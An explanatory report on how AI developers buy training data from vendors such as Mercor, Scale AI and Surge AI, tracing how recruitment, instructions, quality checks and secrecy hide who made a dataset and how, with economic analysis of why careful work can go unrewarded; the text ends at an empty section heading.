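# Opacity in AI Data Supply Chains: What Is Lost When Outside Firms Recruit the Workers and Control the Quality

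## What does an AI developer buy from a data vendor?

AI developers train their models in stages. The first stage uses huge amounts of text, images and sound, much of it copied from the web. The later stages need data that people are paid to produce by labelling pictures, writing sample answers for a chatbot, or judging which of two answers is better. *Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer from the British campaign group Privacy International, places most of the human labour in these later stages.

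AI developers rarely employ data workers themselves. They order data from a data vendor, an outside firm that collects, writes, labels or rates data for a buyer and pays the workers who do it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) treats these vendors as a distinct group of companies, alongside chip makers and cloud providers, and gives Scale AI and Mercor as examples. Because the vendor finds the workers and checks their work, the buyer often receives a finished dataset without a record of who made it, how the vendor chose them, or what the vendor corrected and threw away. How much the missing record matters depends on what the buyer needs to know about the data.

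### One order, from the developer to the worker and back

Suppose a developer finds that its chatbot is weak at chemistry and orders data to improve it. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), an article for The Verge and New York Magazine, uses cases from several kinds of work to describe how such an order tends to run. It draws on interviews with more than thirty data workers and with people inside the data companies. The simplest example of what a developer might order is preference data, which are human judgements of which of several model answers is best. The developer typically uses many such judgements to train a second model to predict what people prefer, then trains the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly.

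The developer chooses a subject, such as chemistry, decides how many thousand comparisons it wants, and gives some instructions on what makes an answer good. It also picks the vendor, often after comparing several. The vendor estimates the cost and then makes most of the decisions about people, including the pay, the job requirements and how to look for candidates.

People outside the vendor do some of the recruiting. A job seeker whom Dzieza calls Katya first saw an advertisement from a company named Crossing Hurdles, which promised copywriting work from $45 an hour. The link took her to Mercor. A firm or agency to which a vendor passes on recruitment or part of the work is called a subcontractor. Mercor also pays several hundred dollars for a successful referral, and one screenwriter found it through a link in a Writers Guild Facebook group. Those who spread the advertisements influence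 who applies, and therefore who judges chemistry answers, even if they never handle the data.

Mercor then interviewed Katya by webcam, using an AI interviewer named Melvin. A few weeks later it offered her a job, on condition that she sign a contract, submit to a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. In the chemistry order, a worker who has passed these steps sees a question and two answers, and picks one answer. Another worker may review the choice. The vendor decides which work to accept and which workers to remove from the project. The workers usually know the developer only as "the client".

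After the vendor delivers a batch, the job stops while the developer checks how the data affect the model. The developer may then take its business elsewhere, or it may decide it wants only organic chemists, in which case the vendor drops everyone else. It may also change the instructions. If the tasks then take longer than the vendor had estimated, the vendor may cut pay or tighten time limits to make people work faster, which the developer never ordered and may not hear about.

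Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza spoke to reported this drift towards harder tasks, less time and less pay. The thirty-odd workers were not a random sample, and Mercor's spokesperson attributed many complaints to people expecting a full-time job from project work. There is stronger evidence for the stop-and-start pattern, since people across the industry described it to him, including a senior employee of a large vendor.

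### The terms for choosing people and checking work

Recruitment covers everything a vendor or its subcontractors do to find, screen, select and keep the data workers, or the people whose voices and faces are recorded. In the chemistry order, it includes the advertisement, the interview and the later removal of everyone but the organic chemists. The removal is a second round of selection, which could reduce a project from two hundred chemists to forty.

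Quality control is everything the vendor or buyer does to prevent, find, correct or discard bad work before delivery. Examples include having a second chemist reread one comparison in ten and giving workers a short test before their first paid task.

One common check is the gold question, an item with a known answer that the vendor mixes into the ordinary work. The vendor might ask a worker to choose between an answer that gives the molar mass of water as 18 grams per mole and one that gives 81. A worker who prefers the second either did not read the answers or does not know enough chemistry. Somebody must already know the right answer to a gold question, so these questions are hard to use for the open-ended judgements that buyers hire experts to make.

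Another check is inter-annotator agreement, which measures how often workers give the same label to the same item. (Annotation means adding a label, rating or correction to a piece of data.) Suppose two chemists compare the same 100 pairs of answers and agree on 80. If each picks the first answer 70 per cent of the time, they would agree on about 58 pairs by chance alone (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here gives (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

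Validity is the degree to which data measure what their user takes them to measure. If the developer wants to know which answer is chemically correct, but workers tend to pick the longer one because it looks more careful, the data partly measure length. Two workers with this habit will often agree with each other, so agreement can be high even when validity is poor. A buyer who sees only the agreement figure cannot tell whether the data are valid.

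### What else developers buy

Ratings of this kind taught chatbots to sound good. By early 2025, according to Dzieza, people in the industry worried that their models sounded smart but were still too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. No such check exists for a legal memo or an advertisement, so developers began paying professionals to write rubrics, which are detailed checklists of what a good answer must contain. Vendors now sell a wide range of products.

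| Product | What the data worker does | What the developer does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Marks what an image, clip or text contains | Trains a model to recognise the same things, such as a pedestrian as opposed to a cyclist |
| Preference data | Picks the better of several answers | Trains a model towards the answers people prefer |
| Expert answers | Writes an ideal reply, sometimes with every step of the reasoning | Gives the model examples to imitate |
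| Grading rubrics | Lists the criteria a good reply must meet | Scores the model's attempts, in training or in tests |
| Training environments | Builds an imitation workplace or piece of software | Lets an AI agent practise long tasks and scores the result |
| Test questions | Writes tasks, often ones that current models fail | Measures what a model can do |
| Voice and face recordings | Speaks or appears on camera under set conditions | Trains and tests systems that handle speech or recognise and generate faces |

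One way to build a training environment is what Mercor calls world-building. A group of lawyers, bankers or consultants gets email accounts, calendars and chat apps and plays a team at an invented company, such as a mining firm considering a move into data centres. The group produces a hundred or more documents. A second team uses them to devise tasks that a model fails when working in this simulated office, and writes the rubrics and ideal answers. Test sets can also consist of environments. *DAYJOB* (2026), a tax-work test by the vendor Surge AI, has 50 environments with 1,789 files.

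One data product is often the raw material for another. An aspiring screenwriter recorded himself pretending to ask a chatbot for a fitness plan while pots clanged in the kitchen. Audio like his may go to someone like Ernest, a former online tutor. He listened to minute-long clips at a tenth of their normal speed and marked to the millisecond when each person started and stopped talking. The dataset a developer receives can therefore contain the work of several groups who never met, and the vendor may have recruited them in different ways and checked their work by different standards.

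### From open crowds to paid professionals

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk, one of the first large crowdwork sites, in 2005. A buyer posts small tasks at a price, and workers take them. The buyer can do much of its own checking on such a site, since it evaluates the answers and pays for those it accepts.

Managed vendors took over that job from the buyer. Some, such as Sama and TELUS Digital, are outsourcing firms that employ or contract staff. Others run worker platforms, sometimes under another name. For example, Scale AI owned a platform called Remotasks, and Kenyan workers who labelled data there did not know of the connection, according to an investigation that Privacy International cites.

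The newer networks sell access to professionals. Mercor began in 2023 as a jobs platform that used AI interviews to match overseas engineers with technology companies, and changed its business after AI developers kept asking it for people to produce training data. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) lists bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors among the recruits of Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys by October 2026.

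None of this replaced the older arrangements. According to the background in *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), technology companies in richer countries typically outsource annotation to workers in Africa, Asia and Latin America, most of whom find the work through microtask platforms such as Appen and Clickworker. Other researchers class Appen as an outsourcing firm, so the categories are loose. The clearer change is in who selects the workers and checks their work. Buyers could do much of both on an open site, but they hand most of it over when they hire a managed vendor or a professional network.

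### The trade in 2026

Mercor is the vendor with the most recent public figures, many of which it supplied itself. Riley (2026) reported in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that the company raised the money in November 2026. In July, its co-chief executive Brendan Foody had claimed that annualised revenue, one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, passed $2 billion in June. Qiezi (2026), in *The AI "Data Factory" behind OpenAI and Anthropic*, a Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting on a financial document, put revenue for the first half of the year at $614 million. About 91 per cent of that came from developers of foundation models, and about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors. The named clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Dina (2026) noted in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Meta was also a client, but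 Mercor lost its business because of a security breach at Mercor.

The size of the workforce is harder to establish. Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that more than five million experts in Mercor's network are "getting paid" to train models. But Mercor told Dzieza that around 30,000 professionals work on its platform in a week, and The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times reprint, reports that the company pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. The five million are presumably people who have signed up or worked at some point. Divided evenly among 30,000 contractors, $4 million a day is a little over $130 each, or twenty minutes' pay at the rate offered to attorneys. Neither the headcount nor the top rate indicates who produced any particular dataset.

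The rivals' figures are older. Surge AI had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024 and Scale AI a reported $870 million, according to a July 2025 report summarised by OODA Loop, a technology-news site. Sacra, an investor-research firm, estimates that Surge has roughly 50,000 contractors and 130 employees, and that about a dozen AI labs drove most of its growth. With nearly 400 contractors per employee, Surge must rely on contractors or software for most of the day-to-day checking. Scale lost business after Meta took a 49 per cent stake in it in June 2025, because Meta's competitors feared that Meta would learn their research priorities. Smaller vendors are also raising money. Snorkel AI raised $350 million at a $3.5 billion valuation in September 2026, according to Deutscher (2026), *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia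 in 2027, partly to win Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

A large buyer uses many vendors at once. For *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a 2026 study for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, Silva searched media reports, trade union statements and company publications for firms that supply human data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. She found at least 30. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Some relationships will not appear in public sources, so the true number is probably higher. Twenty of the 30 are headquartered in the United States, though many recruit worldwide.

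Data vendors generally depend on their clients more than their clients depend on them. Silva found that a single client can account for 14 to 48 per cent of a vendor's revenue. Appen lost about 30 per cent of its revenue when Google dropped it in 2024. A client that large could presumably insist on detailed records if it wanted them.

A reliable revenue figure for the whole trade is hard to find. Silva quotes a market-research forecast of $10.2 billion by 2034, which looks low because Mercor alone already claims revenue at a rate of $2 billion a year.

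### Two kinds of missing knowledge

*Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) argues that developers can better judge a dataset's risks and whether it suits their purpose if they can see how others made it. A buyer can lack this information for two different reasons.

Sometimes the vendor knows how a dataset was made and the buyer doesn't. Mercor interviews its applicants, runs background checks, logs their working time and removes people from projects, so it presumably has files on all this. A recruiting agency knows where it advertised. Together, such files would make up much of a process record, which covers how a dataset was made, from recruitment and instructions to checks, corrections and discards. The record may be split among three companies, while the buyer has only rows of questions, answers and choices. A contract or a law could require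 the companies to share this information with the buyer, and an audit could uncover it.

In other cases nobody recorded how the work was done. Dzieza describes a television writer, Chris, who feared dismissal for exceeding the target time. He switched off the monitoring software while he read instructions and kept working unpaid when he ran over, so the logged time is shorter than the time he worked. A retail expert whose target had fallen from eight hours a task to three and a half also switched the software off. She asked Copilot and ChatGPT for help, then had another chatbot make the result sound more human. The data companies forbid this because they sell verified human expertise. A buyer with every file the vendor holds could still believe she had worked alone.

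Simple omissions have the same effect. If no one asked the chemists why they preferred an answer, or kept the comparisons that a reviewer rejected, the buyer cannot get that information later. It can only arrange for better records on the next order or look for traces in the data it already has.

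## Where does the buyer lose sight of the work?

Buyers lose information about a dataset at every step between order and delivery, partly because they pay vendors to handle those steps. *Whose AI Dream?* (Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, 2022) draws on interviews conducted between December 2020 and July 2021 with 25 annotators in India, ten people who run or manage annotation projects, and twelve "requesters", mostly engineers and managers who depend on annotated data. The requesters had "little to no idea of who the annotators are", and knew as little about how the annotators were trained or did the work.

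All twelve requesters cared most about quality and cost. Some were engineers who did not want to spend their time managing a crowd, so they thought a managed firm was worth the extra money. Requesters then dealt with the firm's client managers instead of having the little contact they might have had with workers on an open site. Only two considered such contact unnecessary, and others thought knowing more about production would improve the data over a long collaboration.

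The study included only twelve requesters, and most of its annotators labelled images for self-driving cars. The evidence on chatbot data is more scattered, but it shows gaps at many of the same points.

### Turning the request into instructions

At the start the buyer knows more than anyone else, because it knows what the data are for. Someone then has to turn that purpose into rules that workers can apply to thousands of items, and the vendor's staff often make some of those rules.

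*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes several weeks of fieldwork at two annotation companies in 2019. One, in Buenos Aires, employed around 200 data workers, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods. The other, in Sofia, relied on about 60 freelancers, who were refugees and migrants from the Middle East. The researchers also interviewed managers at larger annotation companies and staff at a Berlin firm that commissions labelled images, bringing the total to 24 interviews.

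In Buenos Aires, a potential client sent footage of a petrol station and asked for a count of the vehicles by type, without saying which types. The team agreed on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans. While counting, they added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks, and wondered whether an SUV was a car. The client would see the final categories in the results, but would need the team's notes to learn that the categories had changed partway through, or whether anyone had gone back over the earlier footage.

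Detailed instructions can also change on their way to the workers. In Sofia the founder, Eva, explained them in English, and a project manager, Ali, repeated them in Arabic for those who needed it. One client wanted faces sorted by sex, age and ethnicity, with labels such as "Caucasian" and "Latino". An intern at the company said that some staff lacked the vocabulary to explain such categories to the refugees. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem, based on interviews with 30 people from universities and companies who had built datasets intended to be fair. One of them had let translators decide how to express the project's concepts in Spanish.

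A vendor may also add its own rules. In July 2025 Business Insider alerted Surge AI to a spreadsheet that anyone could open on Google Drive. Surge had reportedly made it for workers writing prompts and answers to train Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, the spreadsheet listed more than 120 websites that the workers could use, including Harvard, Bloomberg and the Mayo Clinic, and more than 50 that they had to avoid, including the New York Times, Reddit and Stanford University. Anthropic told Business Insider that it had not known about the list.

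Tom's Guide guessed that the bans had to do with copyright or licensing, and noted that Reddit had recently sued Anthropic over its use of data. Anthropic therefore had a reason to distance itself from the list, and its denial rests on its word. If the denial is true, a vendor decided which sources could shape the training answers for a leading chatbot, and Anthropic learned of this from a journalist. It could have learned little about the list from the answers themselves, because an answer based on the Mayo Clinic's website looks the same whether the worker chose that source freely or took it from a list.

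Buyers can keep control of this step if they write the specification and follow the trial run. *AIMS.au* (2025) is a dataset built from companies' statements about modern slavery. Specialists in machine learning, business and human rights wrote the specification, and the annotation company tried it on a small sample. When the errors formed a pattern, the team revised the specification and repeated the trial.

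### Finding and screening workers

Vendors' entry requirements can be hard to guess from outside. All 25 annotators in the Indian study had degrees in engineering or technology because the firms insisted on them. A manager in Kenya explained that requiring a degree was a quick way to filter for English and computer skills. Many firms also set a programming test, although none of the 25 had to program on the job. Experience could count against an applicant, since experienced annotators expected more money.

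Nearly half of the annotators had heard of the job from a friend, a classmate or a fellow graduate. Annotators typically left after 12 to 18 months, and the firms regarded this turnover as a source of diversity. Wang and colleagues object that a firm that keeps the same hiring criteria will replace its annotators with similar people. A buyer who hears only that the vendor regularly refreshes a diverse workforce could easily assume that the new annotators differ from the old ones.

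Some buyers ask about the workers, but vendors may refuse to reveal who they are, where they live or what groups they belong to, Zhao and colleagues report from interviews held between November 2023 and March 2024. One participant pointed out that asking workers about certain personal attributes may be illegal in some countries, in which case the vendor may not know either. Another believed pay was fair across countries but could not get exact numbers because the vendor treated them as confidential. Zhao and colleagues present these as individual cases and do not say how many of the 30 participants had the same trouble. They also chose people who had tried to build fair datasets, so their participants were more likely than most buyers to ask.

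The *AIMS.au* team would only hire a company that accepted clauses on subcontracting, modern slavery, diversity and fair pay for the annotators. It knew that most of the annotators were students or graduates whom the company had interviewed and vetted. The team estimated that the company received at least $18 per hour of annotation, but the company also had to cover its managers and profit from that amount, so the annotators may have earned much less.

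The vendor may not have recruited the workers itself. Miceli and colleagues found that annotation companies sometimes pass on parts of a large project when they are short of people. The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya* summarises an investigation by the news site Rest of World into Chinese firms whose subcontractors manage Kenyan workers through WhatsApp groups. Daily performance rankings appear in the groups, and a whole team can lose its job for missing a quota. Each worker's normal load was 26,000 videos a day, or about one every 1.7 seconds for someone working twelve hours. Payal Arora, a professor at Utrecht University, told Rest of World that such chains make accountability nearly impossible. A developer at the top of one may know the first company's name but nothing about the workers.

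### Confirming who is working

A vendor that has screened its workers still has to check that the person it screened is the one doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* is an undercover investigation of Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade accounts for Outlier, a Scale AI company that pays people to train chatbots. Outlier adjusts pay to the worker's country, so an account registered in Spain or Canada is worth more than one registered in India. The owner of a higher-paying account can sell it, or let someone in a poorer country do the work and split the money with them.

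The reporters first posed as a Spanish resident called Bartolome. Felix, who had a Kenyan phone number, began to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name. He hid his location with a residential proxy, which made his internet traffic appear to come from a private home in Spain. Outlier sent a confirmation message to Bartolome's phone and asked for photo ID. The reporters stopped at that point. Felix said he obtained ten false accounts a day.

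Next they posed as a Romanian called Tudor, who offered people 40 per cent of his account's earnings to do the work. All the Kenyans who discussed it with him said they could get past the location checks. One said he had skills in maths, chemistry and biology. He had recently worked on a Canadian account, whose owner let him keep half the pay. Another offered a team for maths, physics and chemistry, but complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

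Some of this is sales talk. One seller took $100 from the reporters and never handed over the account, and the reporters did not follow any job from a false registration to a finished task. But two of the workers produced screenshots or other evidence of accounts they had used, and an American student in Germany who works for Outlier had noticed that the company was banning many more people. AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who sign up are the ones who do the work. Outlier answered with a general statement about identity checks, fraud detection and the removal of suspicious accounts. The investigation does not estimate how much work is done through borrowed accounts, so the practice could be anything from a nuisance to a large share of the work on some projects.

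When it does happen, the vendor's records are wrong. Outlier's files would list a verified Canadian and that person's education, and Outlier could pass this information on in good faith.

Buyers also have to trust vendors that a human did the work. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes an open preference dataset from Nvidia, reports that the vendors Scale AI and Translated took several measures to stop annotators from using language models. The vendors also hired and managed the annotators and obtained their consent to the use of the data. Nvidia's assurances on these points presumably rest on what the vendors told it.

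### Assigning tasks and answering questions

Vendors usually decide which of their workers will do a given project. *Quality Assured* (2024), a comparison of annotation providers, let four companies pick the 216 annotators to reproduce how a commercial project typically runs. Open platforms leave more of the choice to the workers, who tend to pick easy or well-paid projects, according to *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025).

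When workers compete for tasks, those who are free at the right moment and work fast will contribute far more to the dataset than others on the same project. On one Mercor project that Dzieza describes, managers would announce on Slack that tasks were coming in half an hour. Everyone then dropped what they were doing and grabbed as many as they could before a progress bar reached zero. The vendor presumably logs who took which task, but a buyer who receives 5,000 judgements without worker identifiers cannot tell whether a hundred people made fifty each or ten people made most of them.

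Deadlines also affect how well workers understand the task. Indian annotation firms usually trained people for a few days before each project, but some skipped the training to impress the client with their speed. Workers who joined midway through a project learned by sitting next to a colleague. The client would notice the quick delivery and might well be pleased with it, perhaps without knowing that the training had been skipped.

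Workers inevitably meet cases the instructions do not cover. In Buenos Aires, an annotator with a question asked a reviewer, who could take it to the team leader, then to a quality analyst and finally to the client's contact person. The Indian firms passed questions up in a similar way, and only problems that nobody at a lower level could solve reached the client. The client therefore never heard about questions that a team leader answered confidently, whether or not the answer was right.

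Some doubtful cases never prompt anyone to ask a question. Ali told Miceli and colleagues that nobody had asked him anything about the project on faces. When the researchers asked how he could tell whether a woman was over 65, he zoomed in on the skin around her eyes and said that everything was clear. A client who counted the questions raised during the project would have concluded that the categories worked well.

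Answers to annotators' questions are often stored separately from the data, if at all. The Indian annotators discussed problems in WhatsApp groups and other chat tools. The Sofia company used a Slack channel and called people into the office when their labels diverged. If a team leader answers a question in the second week, the answer may change every label from then on, while the first week's labels still follow the earlier interpretation. To find where the labeling changed, the buyer would need the chat history and the date of each label.

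A vendor's platform may give buyers no way to talk to the workers. One dataset builder whom Zhao and colleagues interviewed could not collect workers' feedback directly because of how the vendor had designed its platform. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* warns that, without direct contact with the workers, it may be unrealistic to expect acceptable labels on a difficult task that requires a trained eye.

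### Reviewing, correcting and discarding

The Indian firms typically checked work three times before delivery. First, a checker, one for every four or five annotators, looked at every label in every file. A senior checker then examined a random sample, and the project manager did a last check. After this the accuracy was usually around 98 per cent, and some annotators said their firms demanded no errors at all.

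A client who knows only the final accuracy can't tell how much the reviewers changed. Suppose a vendor delivers 1,000 labels that are 98 per cent accurate, so 20 are wrong. The reviewers may have altered only 20 labels if the annotators originally got 40 wrong, but they must have altered at least 180 if the annotators got 200 wrong. In the second case, nearly a fifth of the dataset reflects the judgement of the reviewers, a much smaller group than the annotators.

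The buyer can lose sight of the work when labels are corrected. Checkers sent mistakes back to the annotators, who corrected them first thing the next morning. Unless the software keeps a history, the new label replaces the old one, and the buyer loses the chance to see whether the annotator had been careless or had disagreed with the checker for a good reason.

Some of what reviewers know is never recorded in any system. One annotation tool tended to shift the boxes drawn around objects just before it crashed. An automatic check could not catch the error, but reviewers who knew about the crashes watched for it. If such a reviewer leaves, or the client takes the same tool to another vendor, the next team has to discover the problem for itself.

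The number of people involved makes it harder to reconstruct who decided what. Both companies in the fieldwork had reviewers and quality analysts above the annotators, and often team leaders or project managers in between. Some large clients hired consultants to assess the work, or gave the same data to several companies and compared the results. In their 2019 fieldwork, Miceli and colleagues found that no one recorded who had taken part in a decision or what criteria they had used. Software may log more of these steps now, but a log can show that a reviewer changed "car" to "van" without showing why.

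### Merging and delivering

Silva's study for SOMO showed that large developers use many vendors. Developers may combine the data these vendors deliver. If a developer doesn't mark which rows came from which vendor, it mixes data from people who passed different tests and interpreted the instructions differently. In doing so, the buyer may discard information it already had.

The vendor may also delete its copy. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenyan data labellers make modern slavery allegations against AI company Appen* includes a reply in which Appen states that it deletes all data after delivery because the customer owns the copyright. Appen probably means the images and labels, since it cites its audit records of a worker's logins in the same reply. Finding out later who labelled what would require matching the client's rows to the vendor's worker records, which may be impossible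 if neither company kept a common identifier.

### An order with the duties on paper

In 2023, researchers training a chatbot to be helpful without being harmful published an unusually full account of how they had shared the work with an annotation firm. They had considered Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork, but preferred a local firm they could meet in person and sign legal agreements with.

The firm recruited, trained and managed the workers and assigned their tasks. Of about 200 candidates, 70 passed the screening. To pass, they needed good English and had to match at least 90 per cent of an answer key the researchers had written. The firm's own checkers reviewed each batch against the researchers' standards. They also collected the workers' questions and discussed them with the researchers in frequent, sometimes daily, meetings.

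The researchers then examined at least a tenth of every batch. They accepted a batch if they agreed with at least 90 per cent of the labels in the sample, and two of them had to approve any rejection. They chose 90 per cent partly because perfect agreement would have cost too much and partly because insisting on it might have pushed the workers towards the researchers' own biases.

This is far more than most of the requesters in the Indian study knew about their data, but the account omits where the firm found the 200 candidates and why 130 of them dropped out. Some may have had poor English or made careless mistakes. Others may have disagreed with the researchers about what counts as harmful, in which case the test selected people who already shared the researchers' view.

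It also leaves out how many batches the researchers rejected and how the difficult cases were settled in the meetings. The researchers could presumably have supplied both. They were less able to report what the firm's checkers had corrected or thrown out, because they received each batch after that review.

### What the workers do not know

Workers often know as little about the buyer as the buyer knows about them, and developers and vendors have commercial reasons to keep it that way. Mercor's projects have code names, and a worker who discovers the client's identity is not allowed to tell even a colleague. One Mercor agreement lets workers say only that they provide expertise in their field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. Some workers are so afraid of breaking the rules that they replace the code names with their own on public forums, such as "Poe" for "Raven".

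The purpose of the work can be just as unclear. Ernest, who marked the pauses in recorded conversations, guessed that he was helping chatbots speak more naturally, but no one had told him. People who acted out office life for Mercor didn't know how many others were doing the same, though a team name like "Management Consulting World No. 133" suggested hundreds or even thousands.

Secrecy explains only part of this. For a project in Sofia, Ali chose people to mark the damage on photographs of cars, briefed them and reviewed their work. He did not know what the photographs were for and had not asked, because the instructions normally contained everything he needed. Eva was the only person on the team who could say anything about their purpose, and she believed that the client was developing an app for insurers.

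Workers who don't know what the data is for have trouble judging which mistakes matter, and those who try to work it out may be dismissed. An Indian annotator told Wang and colleagues about a client who rejected a set of road images because the labels did not separate dry grass from gravel, which the original guidelines had not asked for. The annotator argued that the distinction was pointless wherever a fence stood beside the road, since the car would keep its distance from the fence anyway. His superiors called this laziness. The client may have had another use for the distinction, but no one explained it to him. Of the twelve requesters, only one worked for a company that actively told annotators how their data had improved its model.

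People who sell recordings of themselves or their families also give weaker consent when they don't know the purpose. Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive big tech should be held accountable* describes a 2024 project that asked workers in Brazil, Colombia and Mexico for images of children aged up to 17. Ten videos of a child blowing out candles, kicking a ball or playing in water earned between $2 and $20. Appen did not answer questions about what the project was for or who the client was. Unless it told the parents more, they sold the videos without knowing who would use them or for what.

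## Why do buyers and vendors keep the process hidden?

Buyers are secretive mainly to hide their plans from competitors, whereas vendors also have reasons to keep information from buyers.

### What a buyer's orders reveal

A developer that orders 5,000 comparisons in organic chemistry reveals that its model is weak in that subject and that it thinks the weakness is worth fixing. The instructions reveal more, because they describe what the developer counts as a good answer. A competitor who obtained them could skip much of the trial and error that went into writing them.

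Developers therefore rely on confidentiality agreements that bar the vendor from revealing what it learns from the work. The vendor makes its workers promise the same, so Mercor's workers may not name the client even to a colleague. These agreements can also keep bad news from the buyer. A chemist who thinks the instructions are wrong can tell the vendor, but she may break her contract if she tells anyone else.

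Clients' reactions to Meta's stake in Scale AI suggest how much they value this secrecy. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale and hired its founder. Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* reports that Scale's customers had been giving it unreleased model outputs, safety data, grading rubrics and plans for future models. Google had intended to spend about $200 million with Scale that year but pulled back. OpenAI cut ties within days, but it had begun winding down the work before the deal. Its spokesperson, cited in Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025), said that Scale met only a small fraction of its data needs. Google's decision is therefore better evidence that the stake itself mattered.

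Owning 49 per cent of Scale would not automatically have let Meta see what Google had ordered. Scale could have kept its clients' projects separate, but Google would have had trouble checking whether it had. Meta's stake was public, so clients could at least act on that knowledge.

Mercor may face similar doubts. Foody lists Nvidia, which trains its own models, among the investors in Mercor's November 2026 funding round, but doesn't give the size of its share. He also advertises that AI labs and other companies draw on the same experts and evaluation methods: "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other." This may attract clients with little experience of training models, but it may not attract a lab that spent years developing its methods, especially if Mercor also wins as clients the Chinese developers that The Information reports it is seeking.

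### What a vendor has to sell

A vendor's main assets are its pool of workers and its methods for testing them. A client who knew the workers' names could hire them directly. About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors, so a worker receives roughly $100 of every $150 a client pays. If the client offered that worker $120 directly, it would save $30 and the worker would earn $20 more. The client would have to do its own recruiting and checking, but this could be worthwhile for a few excellent workers.

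Testing methods also lose value when they become known. A rival vendor can copy a good screening test, and workers who have seen the gold questions can answer those carefully and rush through the rest.

Some vendors have worse things to hide, such as borrowed accounts, unnamed subcontractors or a large share of rejected work. Clients can't easily tell these vendors from ones that are protecting a good method.

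### Good work can become unprofitable

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof showed that good products can disappear from a market when only the sellers know their quality. His main example was used cars, but the argument also applies to data.

Suppose a careful batch of chemistry comparisons costs a vendor $30,000 to produce and is worth $40,000 to the developer. A careless batch costs $10,000 and is worth $15,000. If the developer could tell the two apart, it would pay between $30,000 and $40,000 for a careful batch, and both sides would gain.

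Now suppose the developer can't tell careful batches from careless ones and believes that half are careful. It will then pay no more than $27,500, the value of an average batch. A careful vendor would lose at least $2,500 on each sale and would have to take less care or leave the market. Once the developer realises that only careless batches remain, it will pay no more than $15,000. In this example, careful vendors can survive only if the developer believes that at least 60 per cent of batches are careful, because an average batch is then worth $30,000.

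The real market has not collapsed like this. Developers place repeated orders and test how each batch affects the model, so a careless vendor risks losing the next order. Recruiters would also be unlikely to advertise $400 an hour for attorneys if buyers cared only about price. But a law licence is much easier to verify than the care a lawyer takes over a task, so a buyer may pay for expertise and still get hasty work.

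Buyers can easily compare prices and delivery dates, so vendors have a reason to compete on them. The Indian annotation firms that skipped training to impress clients with their speed were responding to this incentive. Akerlof's model also assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell, but a data vendor may not know it if its workers have hidden how they did the job.

### Careless work can pay better

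Economists call this second difficulty moral hazard. People may take less care when someone else bears the consequences and can't see how hard they work. This can happen even if the vendor has recruited excellent chemists.

Suppose the vendor pays $10 per comparison. If a chemist reads carefully, she needs 20 minutes for each one, gets 95 per cent right and earns $30 an hour. If she skims, she needs five minutes, gets 75 per cent right and earns $120 an hour. The vendor rechecks one comparison in ten and refuses to pay for any mistake it finds. When she skims, she makes three mistakes an hour, of which the vendor finds 0.3 on average. She loses $3 and still earns $117 an hour, almost four times what she would earn by working carefully.

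Each hour, skimming earns the worker $90 more than careful work and leads to 0.285 more discovered mistakes, so careful work would pay better only if each discovered mistake cost her more than about $316 (90 / 0.285). A vendor could hardly fine her that much, but it could dismiss her, which would cost her as much if she expected at least another eleven hours of careful work. The threat of dismissal is weaker when projects stop without warning, as they often do in this trade, because she may lose the work anyway.

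Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush but rewards working slowly. Vendors respond with time targets and monitoring software, which some workers switch off.

The vendor faces the same temptation as the chemist. If the developer pays for each batch it accepts and can't see how many times the vendor reviewed the work, the vendor saves money with every review it skips.

In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), Bengt Holmström showed that even imperfect information about effort can let both sides agree on a better contract. Logs of how long each comparison took or how many labels reviewers changed would provide such information. Buyers and vendors could therefore both gain from sharing parts of the process record, unless the cost of keeping it or the vendor's fear of exposure outweighs the benefit.

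### Not knowing can be convenient

A buyer may also prefer not to know too much. When journalists found Surge AI's list of banned websites, Anthropic could answer that it had not known about the list. A developer that had approved every instruction could not have given that answer. A buyer that leaves the details to its vendor can also say it did not know about low pay far down a chain of subcontractors, or about documents that a worker took from a former employer.

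When a developer never asks for records, it is hard to prove that it wants to avoid blame, because it may only want to save time and money. Ignorance is also an unreliable defence. Under American copyright law, for example, a company can be liable for copying material even if it did not know that someone else owned it.

### The Mercor breach

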